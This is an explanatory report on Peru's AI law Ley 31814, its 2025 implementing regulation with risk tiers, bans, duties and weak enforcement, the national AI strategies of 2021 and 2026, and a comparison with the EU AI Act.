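# Peru's AI law (Ley 31814), its 2025 regulation and APEC 2024 in Lima

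## What did Peru's 2021 draft strategy and 2023 AI law set out to do?

Peru governs artificial intelligence mainly through a short law and a much longer regulation. The law, Ley 31814 of July 2023, promotes the use of AI for the country's economic and social development. The regulation puts the law into practice by sorting uses of AI by risk. The government approved it by Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM and published it on 9 September 2025. Peru also has a national AI strategy, which circulated as a draft in 2021 and became official, in a different form, in May 2026.

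Separately, Lima hosted the November 2024 summit of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation), a forum of 21 economies whose commitments are voluntary. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met during the summit and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Peru hosted the summit but was not part of this American and Chinese statement.

### Who makes the rules

The Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital (SGTD), part of the prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, PCM), is Peru's national authority on AI. It already headed the National Digital Transformation System, through which the state coordinates its digital policy. An emergency decree created that system in 2020, according to the minutes of a February cabinet session (Consejo de Ministros, 2026).

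Peru's AI rules take the form of laws, supreme decrees and ministerial resolutions, in descending order of rank. Congress makes, amends and repeals laws under Article 102 of the Constitution, which is cited in a Justice Ministry opinion, *Informe Legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR* (Borda Gonzales, 2026). The executive issues supreme decrees, which can fill in the details of a law but may not contradict it. The preamble to the AI regulation therefore cites the law's final provision, which requires the executive to write the regulation (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025). A ministerial resolution needs only a minister's signature.

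### The 2021 draft

In 2021 the SGTD sought comments on a draft of the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (ENIA), covering 2021–2026. A committee of twelve wrote it, coordinated by Wester Zela Moraya of the SGTD. Most of the other members came from Peruvian universities, and the rest included data scientists at an insurer and a bank. The committee drafted version 1.0 in February, showed version 2.0 to a group of "friendly collaborators" in March, and in April invited suggestions on version 3.0 from the public in Peru and abroad through online forms. The acknowledgments name more than sixty people.

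The 2021 draft strategy aimed for Peru to be recognized as a Latin American leader in researching, developing and using AI, and in using it ethically, to speed up development and narrow social gaps. This was ambitious for a country that, by the draft's own account, ranked 98th of 172 in the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights. The draft listed obstacles including brain drain, poor data and political instability, and grouped its proposals under six axes.

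| Axis | Main aims | Examples of proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training and talent | AI skills at every level of education; regional leadership in research and patents; a smaller gap for women and minorities | Compulsory programming classes from the first year of secondary school; doctoral scholarships |
| Economic model | AI in public bodies and key industries; less harm from job displacement | Regulatory sandboxes (trials under lighter rules); a unit to monitor the labour market |
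| Technological infrastructure | Better local computing, with shared use | A national high-performance computing centre; fast fibre links between research centres |
| Data | Regional leadership in open data, including data on biodiversity and native languages | Rewards or penalties to get public and private bodies to publish data |
| Ethics | Regional leadership in responsible use of data and algorithms | A register of public-sector algorithms; impact studies for state systems that classify people |
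| Collaboration | Joint work between universities, companies, the state and foreign partners | Grant criteria that call for at least two universities, one in Lima and one outside |

The word "leadership" recurs in these aims, but the draft sets no figure, deadline or budget for any of them. Its most concrete material is in the ethics axis, which would have required any public body using AI to sort people for benefits, opportunities or sanctions to study the socioeconomic impact first.

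The 2021 draft strategy proposed a National Centre for Innovation and Artificial Intelligence, with a presence across the regions, to carry out much of its plan. The centre would have done its own research, trained people, recommended priority uses to the state, and brought Peruvian researchers back from abroad. A separate high-performance computing centre would have run the country's supercomputers.

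### What the survey can show

The draft drew on a January 2021 survey in which the SGTD asked public institutions whether they used AI or data science. About 20% of the institutions (454) answered, and 7% of those, or roughly 32, said they used AI. Their reported uses included predicting crimes, recognising faces to record attendance, identifying crops from satellite images and assessing customs risk.

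So the Peruvian state was already using AI in 2021, sometimes for sensitive purposes, but the survey doesn't establish how common this was. If the 454 institutions that replied were a fifth of the total, about 1,800 did not reply. The true share using AI would be about 1.4% if none of those institutions used it and about 81% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't narrow the range because institutions chose whether to reply. Those with an AI project to show may have been more likely to answer, in which case 7% is too high. The question also combined AI with data science, while the draft reports the result as use of AI.

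The SGTD's 2025 list, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Catálogo de aplicaciones con inteligencia artificial en el Estado peruano*, does not solve this problem. It counts applications, such as a virtual assistant at the migration authority, rather than the share of institutions that use AI, so comparing it with the earlier data does not show a trend.

### Was the draft ever adopted?

Peru's 2021 AI strategy seems never to have been formally approved. No decree or resolution approving it is known. The cover of the Spanish version calls it a working document for citizen participation, and the English version, the Presidency of the Council of Ministers' *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is marked "First Draft" on its cover. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles Peru has signed, keeps an online catalogue of AI policies. Its entry for Peru, *National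 AI Strategy*, still describes a first draft seeking outside contributions.

Parts of the draft strategy became law by other means. Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM created a national centre for digital innovation and AI under the SGTD, but as a tool for strengthening trust in digital services, a much narrower role than that of the research institute in the draft. The draft also clearly influenced the 2023 law.

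### The strategy that followed

The government approved a national AI strategy only in 2026. Ministerial Resolution 152-2026-PCM, published in the official gazette on 1 May, adopted the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA) 2026–2030, according to the state news agency Andina's *Peru: Government approves National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026). Every public entity must now align its plans with the strategy, name an Artificial Intelligence Officer and then prepare an action plan covering at least three years, with a diagnosis, indicators and priority projects. The resolution also creates a catalogue that the state will use to share data, models and tools.

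The 2021 draft aimed for Peru to catch up with, and then lead, the region in science and industry, while the newer strategy chiefly covers how the state organises and oversees its own use of AI. Andina's launch report, *Peru: Government unveils National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, lists four pillars, which are talent, innovation and entrepreneurship, an ethical and regulatory framework, and citizen participation and collaboration. Infrastructure and data were each a full axis in 2021 but no longer have their own pillars, although the shared catalogue covers some of the data agenda.

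The 2021 draft strategy made proposals for schools, universities, startups and ministries but bound none of them. The ENIA 2026–2030 binds public entities, while companies, academics and citizens may use it as a reference. Public entities still have some flexibility, because they align their plans with the strategy in light of their budgets and capacities.

### How the law came about

The law came after the first strategy and before the second. It began as bill 2775 from the parliamentary group of Renovación Popular, a conservative party. The Congreso de la República press release *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) credits congressman José Cueto Aservi as the bill's author. The bill reached two committees in August 2022.

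The bill drew objections early. The national science council, Concytec, worried that the SGTD's new role in promoting technology could duplicate its own, a warning made in an analysis that Bernal Perez (2022) forwarded in *Informe N° D000034-2022-CONCYTEC-DPP*. The digital rights group Hiperderecho went further and asked Congress to reject the bill. In its *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 2775/2022-CR* (2022), the group argued that the bill addressed no specific public problem, repeated principles already in force by decree, and took almost all of its explanatory memorandum from the draft ENIA, out of context. (The letter is dated January 2022, seven months before the bill went to committee, so January 2023 is more likely.) The SGTD backed the bill before the Science Committee, according to Congreso de la República.

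The original bill had one article telling the SGTD to promote the design of a national strategy and another on the AI centre, but the final law contains neither. Just before the vote, the committee presented a substitute text that, at Cueto's own suggestion, replaced a principle of "supervised security" with a risk-based approach. It also aligned the definitions with the OECD's (Congreso de la República, *Texto sustitutorio*). On 25 May 2023 the full Congress passed the bill by 104 votes to none, with two abstentions, and then waived the usual second vote (Congreso de la República, *Temas tratados en la 12C.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso*, 2023).

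### The law, article by article

The official text, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), consists of a preliminary title, five articles and one final provision. The preliminary title sets out six principles:

- Risk-based security standards: the law promotes a risk-based approach to using and developing AI.
- Plurality of participants: people, companies and institutions, public and private, should take part in the debate on AI policy.
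- Internet governance: the state, the private sector and civil society each have a role in shaping the rules of the internet.
- Digital society: the law values information and knowledge gained through digital technology, and encourages trust, connectivity, talent, education and digital identity.
- Ethical development for responsible AI: ethics is the basis for working out who is responsible for what.
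- Privacy: AI must not infringe people's privacy and must operate safely.

Only the last of these reads like a prohibition, and the law sets no penalty for violating it. The risk-based principle mattered most in the end, because the regulation takes its whole structure from it. But the law itself doesn't name any risk levels or assign any uses of AI to them.

Under Article 1, the law's purpose is to promote AI within the national process of digital transformation, putting people and human rights first, in a setting that ensures ethical, sustainable, transparent, replicable and responsible use. Article 2 declares it in the national interest to promote digital talent and to develop and use AI to improve public services, education, health, justice, policing, defence and practically every other activity. Such a declaration sets a priority but does not by itself oblige anyone to act, and Article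 2 provides no funding. Hiperderecho had objected to including justice, public security and defence, where it thought errors could be devastating, but Congress kept all three.

Article 3 defines four terms. It describes "artificial intelligence" as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's welfare, raise productivity and help meet global challenges. This definition lists hoped-for benefits and cannot be used to decide whether a given program counts as AI. Hiperderecho had criticised the original bill for building a favourable judgement into its definition, and the replacement has the same fault, arguably to a greater degree. The working definition is that of an "AI-based system", which means an electronic-mechanical system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments,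 with varying autonomy. The other two terms are "emerging technologies", defined by a list that runs from robotics to nanotechnology, and "algorithm", defined as a finite, ordered set of steps for solving a problem or making a decision.

Article 4 makes the PCM, acting through the SGTD, the national authority that directs, evaluates and supervises both the use of AI and the promotion of its development. The article also lists six things for the SGTD to promote: AI adoption, professional training, digital infrastructure, public data, ethical guidelines, and collaboration at home and abroad. These are the six axes of the 2021 draft strategy, in a slightly different order and often in the same words. The strategy apparently never took effect, but its axes became the authority's duties. Its more specific proposals, the register of algorithms and the impact studies, were not carried over.

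Article 5 requires the SGTD to report to Congress every year on progress with the national digital transformation policy and the ENIA, although the ENIA was still a draft in 2023. The SGTD must also immediately tell the Intelligence Committee of Congress about serious threats to or breaches of national cybersecurity.

Some early summaries credit the law with more than it contains. For example, *Congreso de la República aprueba ley* (2023), by the law firm PRCP, lists a national centre for high-performance information processing among the authority's functions, but the published law does not include one.

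### Was it Latin America's first AI law?

People often call Law 31814 the first AI law, which is plausible but unproven. PRCP's memo supports a narrower claim, that it was the first text on AI regulation to pass Peru's own Congress. Peru was not early in AI policy more broadly. The 2021 draft lists Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay as countries that had already made progress, with Brazil and Colombia well into implementation. Those were strategies and programmes, however, so they don't disprove a claim about statutes. At most, Law 31814 might be called the first national law devoted to promoting AI. Calling it the first law regulating AI would mislead even if it did come first, because it regulates so little.

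### What the law left open

The 2023 law required almost nothing of companies. It contains no list of banned uses, no test to carry out before deploying a system, no complaints procedure and no fines. It gives the SGTD the task of supervising, but no stated power to inspect or punish. All of that depended on the regulation, which the law's final provision required within ninety working days of the law's entry into force.

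The law was published on Wednesday 5 July 2023, the date on the gazette pages that carry it (El Peruano's *Normas Legales*, 2023). Some sources, including Borda Gonzales, give 4 July, the day President Dina Boluarte signed it. The law took effect on 6 July, and the period of ninety working days, allowing for public holidays, ended around the middle of November 2023.

The executive published the regulation in September 2025, almost twenty-two months after the deadline. It had released a draft for comment only in 2024, and on 28 April 2025 the Science Committee's minutes still listed the regulation as "en elaboración", or in preparation (Congreso de la República, 2025).

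## What does the 2025 regulation ban, and what does it require?

### Sixteen months of drafting

The SGTD published a first draft of the regulation on 2 May 2024, took comments until 1 June and received about a thousand. By September it had a second version, which it asked the government's commission on regulatory quality to exempt from the usual prior analysis of a new rule's effects. The commission refused in October because the second version applied to private companies as well as public bodies. Anaís Zavala Huayzara, an SGTD specialist, explained the refusal to the Science Committee of Congress in April 2025 (transcript in Congreso de la República, *16.ª Sesión Ordinaria*, 2025).

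The SGTD published the second version on 19 November 2024 and held a consultation from 25 November to 6 December. The consultation was less than half as long as the first but drew more than 2,300 comments. Zavala said the SGTD had accepted over 60% of them at least in part. She gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether companies, ministries or rights groups got most of what they wanted. She also expected approval in June 2025, but President Boluarte signed the decree only on 8 September, the day before publication. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Osterling, *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

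The decree restricts the uses of AI more than the first draft did, but requires operators to disclose less. The first draft banned three uses: manipulation and two forms of social scoring, in which a system rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour, according to *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) by Obregón and Espinoza Chavez, two analysts at the telecoms regulator Osiptel. The decree bans six uses. It also introduces impact assessments, which the first draft lacked. Two digital rights groups, Access Now and Hiperderecho, had criticised that omission in their *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024). They had also asked the SGTD to ban the profiling of likely offenders, which the first draft treated only as high-risk, and they largely succeeded.

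The disclosure rules, by contrast, are weaker in the decree than in the drafts. The first draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024), required public bodies to send the SGTD a list of their AI systems every quarter for publication, but the decree does not. The November draft required labels on AI-generated content, according to the legal information service DataGuidance in *Peru: New draft AI regulation opened for comments* (2024). In the decree, a label is one of the ways to inform users.

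Obregón and Espinoza Chavez raised a more basic objection, that restrictions on rights must appear in a law before a regulation can impose them. The final regulation has twice as many bans as the draft they criticised, and Ley 31814 still contains none. A company accused of a prohibited use could therefore try to argue that the executive had no power to prohibit it.

### Who must comply

The decree from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros applies to public bodies, state-owned companies, private organisations, civil society, academia and citizens. Its main duties fall on developers, who design, program or train an AI system, and implementers, who integrate or deploy one in a working process. A company or a ministry can be either or both. A "user" is an individual who interacts with the system, actively or passively. The first draft defined almost anyone who used AI outside personal life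 as an implementer. Access Now and Hiperderecho criticised that definition for not clearly distinguishing the organisation running a system from the person interacting with it.

The decree also defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It adds ten principles to the law's six. One of the ten is respect for copyright while a system is being developed, but the decree has no specific rule on using copyrighted works as training data.

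The regulation has two exceptions. It does not cover personal use, and it does not cover defence and national security systems that meet its principles on fundamental rights, non-discrimination, safety and proportionality, human oversight, and accountability. On a plain reading, a military system that did not meet these principles would be subject to the regulation, but Article 4 does not assign anyone to decide whether a system meets them.

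### Three classes of risk

The regulation classifies uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The same language model could be high-risk when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when it is used to tidy up meeting notes.

A prohibited use has an irreversible, significant and negative impact on fundamental rights or well-being. A high-risk use endangers life, dignity, freedom, physical safety or other fundamental rights, but is legal under set conditions and controls. Everything else is "acceptable risk". The first draft had four levels, and Access Now and Hiperderecho pointed out that it gave no examples or duties for the lower two. Under the decree, companies with acceptable-risk uses must follow data protection law, have internal policies on security, privacy and accountability, and teach their staff about the risks of AI.

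Developers and implementers who are unsure where a system belongs may ask the SGTD, but they don't have to.

### The six prohibited uses

Article 23 prohibits using AI to:

- **Manipulate decisions.** This covers subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, and exploiting people's cognitive, emotional or socioeconomic vulnerabilities to change their behaviour substantially.
- **Create autonomous lethal capacity in the civil sphere.** The ban concerns systems that make decisions without human supervision and could injure or kill.
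- **Carry out mass surveillance** without a legal basis, or with a disproportionate impact on fundamental rights.
- **Infer sensitive traits from biometric data**, such as ethnicity, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. The same item bans rating or classifying people from any kind of data if the results are discriminatory or disproportionate and violate fundamental rights.
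- **Identify people biometrically in real time, in public spaces, in order to categorise them**, with two exceptions described below.
- **Predict that a person will commit a crime** from a profile or an assessment of personality.

The ban on lethal systems applies only in the civil sphere, so it does not cover the armed forces. A military weapon could still violate the principle of human oversight, which is one of the conditions of the defence exception, but that principle is a much vaguer limit than a ban.

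The wording on manipulation is also loose. CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, argues in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026) that it could cover news recommendation algorithms, targeted political advertising or chatbots that promote a point of view, depending on who interprets it. CELE also worries that mass surveillance becomes acceptable once a law authorises it. The article still prohibits surveillance with a legal basis if its impact is disproportionate, but it doesn't require a judge to weigh that impact beforehand, as CELE wants.

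The biometric ban has the widest exceptions. One allows a check whose only purpose is to authenticate someone's digital identity. The other allows real-time identification in the preliminary investigation of serious crimes, and the list is long:

- crimes against life and health, such as aggravated homicide, contract killing, serious injury and femicide
- crimes against liberty, including searches for missing people that help to investigate kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
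- aggravated robbery and extortion
- crimes against the public administration
- money laundering, drug trafficking and illegal mining
- sexual offences, crimes against human dignity and offences under the law on organised crime

The police do not need a court order under this article. CELE fears that the police could use the exception to identify people at a protest if some of them were under investigation for a listed crime.

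Article 23 bans identifying people only when the purpose is to categorise them. Identifying someone means matching a face or voice to a known person, while categorising means assigning the person to a group. Read literally, the ban would not stop a camera network from searching a crowd for one named individual. The exception for investigations suggests that the drafters meant to cover such searches, since it would otherwise hardly be necessary. Access Now and Hiperderecho proposed separate definitions of the two terms in 2024, but the decree defines neither.

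The article also allows systems that help a person assess whether someone took part in a crime that has already happened. These systems must rely on objective, verifiable facts, be transparent and auditable, and have human oversight. The text attaches this exception to the biometric ban, but it fits the ban on predicting crime much better, so the cross-reference is probably wrong.

### The high-risk uses

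Article 24 has eight lettered items, but the letters skip from b to e. It is not known whether the drafters cut two items or mislabelled the list.

| Item | High-risk use | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| a | Managing critical national assets behind essential services such as energy, telecoms, health, transport, water and banking | None |
| b | Assessing children and adolescents in education: admission, learning results, level of education, banned behaviour in exams | Systems that only complement a teacher's assessment |
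| e | Selecting, evaluating, hiring and dismissing workers, or setting their working conditions | None |
| f | Deciding who gets, keeps or has priority for social programmes, and targeting households | None |
| g | Assessing people's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| h | Deciding access to health services and related services that affect life and well-being | None |
| i | Guiding health screening, diagnosis, prognosis or emergency priorities, and evaluating sensitive personal data, including medical records | None |
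| i (continued) | Inferring emotions at work or in educational institutions | Medical or safety purposes |
| j | Any other use that endangers life, safety, rights, freedom or dignity and is also very likely to stigmatise or discriminate, or very hard for humans to supervise | None |

The decree classes the inference of emotions at work and in education as high-risk, but CELE lists it among practices that Peru does not expressly regulate. A quick reader could miss the clause because it follows the one on medical records in the same item, with no separate letter and no space between the two sentences, although it clearly concerns a different use.

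The decree's list of high-risk uses does not mention courts. The first draft classified AI that helps judges interpret law or facts as high-risk, but under the decree such a system is high-risk only if it meets the general test in item j. Peru's judiciary already has an AI assistant, Curia, which Zavala presented to the Congreso de la República as a way to speed up cases and make decisions more predictable.

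### What public bodies and firms must do

| Subject | Public bodies | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users about a high-risk system | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Explaining decisions that affect human rights | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Compulsory for decisions with a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance and basic services | Same rule |
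| Impact assessment of a high-risk system | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Record of how a high-risk system works | No matching duty | Compulsory |
| Technical standards | Must follow ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, when developing systems | Encouraged |
| Digital security audits | Before deployment and throughout operation | No matching duty |
| Source code | Must publish it under an open licence if public money paid for the system | May publish it |

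The first two rows come from Article 25. Before people use a high-risk system, they must receive a clear and simple account of its purpose, its main functions and the kinds of decisions it can make, within the limits of trade secrecy. If the system makes decisions that affect human rights, the people affected are entitled to an explanation of the main criteria and factors, in language they can follow. These duties seem to apply to the state too, although CELE maintains that the state has no equivalent duties. The article binds developers and implementers, which are both defined to include public bodies, and the decree's timetable sets dates for public bodies to apply it.

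Human oversight requires staff who are trained well enough to avoid being swayed by the system's output and who can stop, correct or overrule it.

The rules for public bodies and firms differ most on impact assessments. Under Article 30, a public body must analyse how a high-risk system could harm fundamental rights before building or deploying it, and must fix any problems it finds before the final launch. Article 32 makes nearly the same assessment voluntary for firms. A firm that carries one out must keep the documents for at least three years and may receive official recognition.

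Zavala told Peru's Congress that assessments by firms were among the "proactive measures" the SGTD wanted to encourage. In the same session, she defended extending the regulation to the private sector by arguing that human rights need protection in every sector. That argument is hard to reconcile with leaving the assessments voluntary for firms, because an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system suffers much the same harm whether the employer is a ministry or a private company.

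Because studying a system's risks is voluntary, a cautious company also has a reason not to do it. If it finds a risk, it is expected to act under Article 32, and a court or agency can later ask for the file, which would not exist without the study. The duty to keep a record partly makes up for this, because the record must include the system's data sources, its logic and its expected social and ethical impacts. But the company does not have to test whether those expectations are right.

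### A loan application and a social programme

Suppose a private bank buys an AI system that scores people who apply for loans. The supplier is the developer, the bank is the implementer, and the use is high-risk under item g. The bank must tell applicants beforehand what the system does and what kind of decision it can make. It must also maintain the record, comply with data protection law, and have trained staff who can overrule a score. It does not have to carry out the impact assessment.

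If an AI system turns down a loan applicant, the bank may have to explain the decision. This duty applies when a system "takes" a decision that affects human rights, so the bank could argue that an employee took the decision or that nobody has a human right to a loan. The second argument is weaker if the applicant alleges discrimination, because equal treatment is a fundamental right.

The system could also be prohibited if it discriminates. Article 23 bans classifying people in ways that produce discriminatory results and violate fundamental rights, whatever data the system uses. A credit score that consistently marked down applicants from one ethnic group might therefore be illegal outright. The optional impact assessment is the step most likely to reveal the pattern before launch.

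The bank's fraud detection is exempt from item g. The decree doesn't explain why, but plausible reasons are that a fraud check tests whether an application or payment is genuine, not whether a person deserves credit, and that explaining the check in advance would help people evade it. A fraud system could still be high-risk under item j if it were very likely to discriminate and endangered people's rights.

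Suppose a ministry uses AI to choose which households receive a cash benefit. This use is high-risk under item f, and the ministry has the same duties of notice, explanation and human oversight as the bank. It must also complete an impact assessment before building or deploying the system, and run security audits before launch and during operation. It must publish the source code if public funds paid for the system, and follow the ISO standard if it develops the system itself. It has no express duty to keep a running record of data sources and logic, as the bank must, which is odd given its other duties.

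### The controlled testing environment

Article 17 provides for a controlled testing environment, or sandbox, where developers can build and try out AI systems in isolation before wider use. The authorities may relax rules or grant exemptions for a particular area or sector. Any developer may apply to the SGTD, which manages the sandbox, with a project on subjects such as algorithms for strategic sectors, business tools, productivity or national security. The regulation also encourages small firms and research bodies to take part.

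The article does not specify how the SGTD will choose projects or which rules it can lift. The SGTD must work with other public bodies to settle both in further rules. A supreme decree ranks below a law, so the exemptions presumably can't cover duties that Congress has imposed. Access Now and Hiperderecho had asked for the data protection authority to constantly supervise experiments that involve personal data, but Article 17 gives that authority no specific role.

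### How it compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was the main model for the Peruvian rules, and both texts ban manipulation, some biometric categorisation and predicting crime from profiles. The EU also bans inferring emotions at work and in education, which Peru permits under conditions. It bans indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, which Peru's list of bans does not mention. CELE lists AI meant to influence elections among the European bans, but the EU Act classes that use as high-risk. Peru's high-risk list has no item on elections.

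The EU allows police to use live biometric identification to search for victims of certain crimes and for missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Peru's exception covers some less serious offences and has no such requirement.

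The bank would also face a stricter rule in Europe. Under the EU Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit must assess the impact on fundamental rights. Peru copied the idea of the assessment but made it compulsory only for the state.

Peru has no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, or for frontier models, the most capable of these. The EU Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with additional ones for the most powerful models. Peru's first draft defined a "foundation model" as one trained on a large volume of data and adaptable to diverse tasks, but the decree dropped the term. The decree also sets no threshold of computing power and does not require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. If a Peruvian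 bank built its loan scorer on a foreign company's general-purpose model, the bank's duties would be fairly clear, but it is much less clear whether the foreign company would count as a developer of the scoring system or only of a component in it.

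## How is the regulation enforced, and what has happened since it took effect?

The SGTD supervises the regulation but cannot fine anyone for breaking it. When it suspects a breach, it refers the matter to another public body, which applies its own law. A company that ignores the AI rules therefore risks a penalty mainly when it has also broken another law, such as the data protection law.

### What the SGTD can do

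Supervision of a public body's AI starts with its digital government committee, which must lead and evaluate the body's important AI projects with help from the officers for digital security, data governance and personal data. Companies may adopt these roles but don't have to.

The SGTD monitors prohibited and high-risk uses through the office that runs its National Digital Security Centre. It can request information to evaluate a system's risks or check compliance, and it can send recommendations and technical alerts. The decree from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros sets no deadline for answering these requests and no penalty for refusing. It also does not expressly allow the SGTD to inspect premises or order a company to switch a system off.

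The SGTD can also issue binding opinions on what the AI rules mean, which may turn out to be its strongest power. It could use one to decide whether refusing someone a loan "affects human rights", or whether the foreign supplier of a general-purpose model counts as a developer of the system a Peruvian bank builds on that model. But an opinion can only interpret the rules, so it can't create a fine.

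If public officials are suspected of failing to apply the regulation, the SGTD reports them to the Comptroller General, who audits the Peruvian state. If a suspected breach involves intellectual property, personal data or other fundamental rights, the SGTD informs the authority that can investigate and punish it.

The decree sets no fines of its own because its drafters had little legal room to create them. Under Peru's general law on administrative procedure, Law 27444, only a norm with the rank of law can give a public body the power to punish or set the penalties. A supreme decree ranks lower, and Ley 31814 contains no penalties whose details the decree could fill in. The drafters could have asked Congress to pass penalties first.

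The SGTD also received no new money, since every institution involved must pay for its part out of its existing budget. The SGTD's budget might be enough for answering queries and forwarding complaints, but examining a bank's credit model takes specialists and time.

### Penalties under other laws

The clearest legal basis for a fine is Law 29733, on personal data, which the regulation names as the source of penalties for data protection breaches. The maximum fine is 100 UIT, a tax unit worth 5,500 soles in 2026, which comes to 550,000 soles (roughly US$160,000). A fine also may not exceed 10% of the offender's gross annual income. Fines under consumer law can be higher. Indecopi, the agency for consumer protection, competition and intellectual property, can fine a company up to 450 UIT (about 2.5 million soles) for the most serious offences against consumers, which can include discrimination.

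The Comptroller General's work concerns the conduct of officials, so a referral there could end someone's career but would not fine a private supplier.

Criminal law may also apply. Law 32314, which Congress passed in April 2025, before the regulation existed, makes the misuse of AI an aggravating factor in crimes. An aggravating factor allows a heavier sentence for an existing crime, such as a fraud in which the offender clones the voice of the victim's relative to ask for money, but it does not create a new offence. A use that the regulation prohibits is therefore not automatically criminal, and this law does not punish a company that merely keeps poor records.

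Some duties have no obvious penalty. A firm that neglects record-keeping and human oversight while handling personal data lawfully and treating its customers fairly has broken the regulation, but it is hard to say which agency could fine it. In a column on fines in *IA y regulación en Perú*, Michell Aynosa (2026) describes AI as a regulatory risk for Peruvian companies, greatest where it affects people's rights, safety or access to services. Breaches in those areas are also the most likely to fall under another law.

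### Following one complaint

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down a loan applicant in October 2026, and the bank refuses to explain why. The applicant suspects discrimination.

The applicant can send an alert through the AI channel on the PCM's website. Anyone may use the channel to report a prohibited use or a breach of a developer's or implementer's duties, and parents or guardians may do so for children. The SGTD handles alerts under a protocol that it has to write itself. It can ask the bank for the system's record, but the decree does not set a time limit or require the SGTD to tell the applicant what it found. If the SGTD sees harm to fundamental rights, it forwards the information to the competent authorities.

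The data protection authority, part of the Justice Ministry, would look at how the bank used her personal data. Law 29733 gives people a right not to face significant decisions based only on automated profiling. This right has an exception for contract negotiations, which presumably include loans, although she may still present her side. Her case would be stronger if the data were inaccurate or the bank had no right to use it.

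Indecopi could consider whether the bank discriminated against her as a consumer. She would need evidence that the system marks down people like her, and the bank holds that evidence. Indecopi could ask the bank for its record of how the system works, but the bank may never have tested it for discrimination.

The applicant may skip the SGTD and complain directly to Indecopi, the data protection authority or the police's cybercrime division. This is probably the better route for someone who wants a ruling on her own case, since those bodies can open proceedings themselves. The SGTD's channel makes more sense for a problem that affects many people or doesn't fit any one agency.

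If a ministry's system had refused her a cash benefit instead, the SGTD could report the responsible officials to the Comptroller General. Doing so would not get her the money, so she would still have to appeal against the refusal under the ordinary rules of administrative procedure.

### The timetable

Most of the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, including the bans on prohibited uses and the SGTD's supervisory powers. Later dates apply to the transparency duties and to the specific obligations of public bodies and private firms, such as human oversight.

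| Date | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | Bans and supervision apply | Bans and supervision apply |
| 10 September 2026 | Executive, Congress, judiciary and autonomous constitutional bodies | Uses in health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| 10 September 2027 | Social health insurance, regional governments, public universities, state-owned companies and most other public bodies | Uses in transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
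| 10 September 2028 | Larger municipalities (types A to C) | Uses in production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| 10 September 2029 | No further groups | All other uses |
| No date | Optional for the smallest municipalities (types D to G) | Not applicable |

The smallest municipalities can decide, based on their resources, whether to take on the transparency duties and the obligations of public bodies. They can't opt out of the bans, such as the one on using AI to predict who will commit a crime.

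Small firms, those with annual sales between 150 and 1,700 UIT (about 825,000 to 9.35 million soles), have a separate compliance date, presumably meant as relief. It gives a small lender until 2027, while a large bank had until 2026. In some other sectors, however, small firms seem to get less time than large ones. If the date for small firms replaces the date for their sector, a small agricultural company must comply in 2027 and a large one only in 2028, and a small film studio must comply two years before a large one. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, and the SGTD could fix it with a binding opinion that the later date applies.

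The sectors also overlap. A bank's credit scoring has been subject to the rules since September 2026, but the bank could argue that its use of AI to screen job applicants belongs to the labour sector, where compliance isn't due until 2027.

### What had been done by December 2026

The September deadline seems to have held. Two days beforehand, the technology lawyer Óscar Montezuma (2026) described it in *Tablero digital 2026* as the first compulsory compliance date for the five private-use sectors. On 14 September, the business newspaper Gestión reported that the period had expired for private organisations using AI in the economy and finance (Ramirez Huancayo (2026), *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*). No extension is known. These reports do not show how many banks or hospitals were ready when the duties began.

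Gestión's headline about more control over bank loans made with AI is fair if "control" means the banks' own duties of notice and human oversight. It overstates the change if readers take it to mean that a public agency now checks each credit model before a bank uses it.

The decree required the SGTD to approve ethical guidelines within 180 working days, a period that ended around the beginning of June 2026. The SGTD must also issue guidelines on algorithmic transparency and rules for impact assessments, but these have no deadline. None of the three is known to have appeared by December 2026. The PCM did approve the ENIA 2026–2030 within its one-year limit.

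*Estándares Éticos de la IA para el Gobierno Digital de Perú* (December 2024) sets out principles of human dignity, fairness, transparency, robustness and responsibility, and discusses what to do when they conflict. It could be mistaken for the missing ethical guidelines that the regulation requires, but it predates the decree by nine months and concerns digital government. The required guidelines must also cover private developers and implementers.

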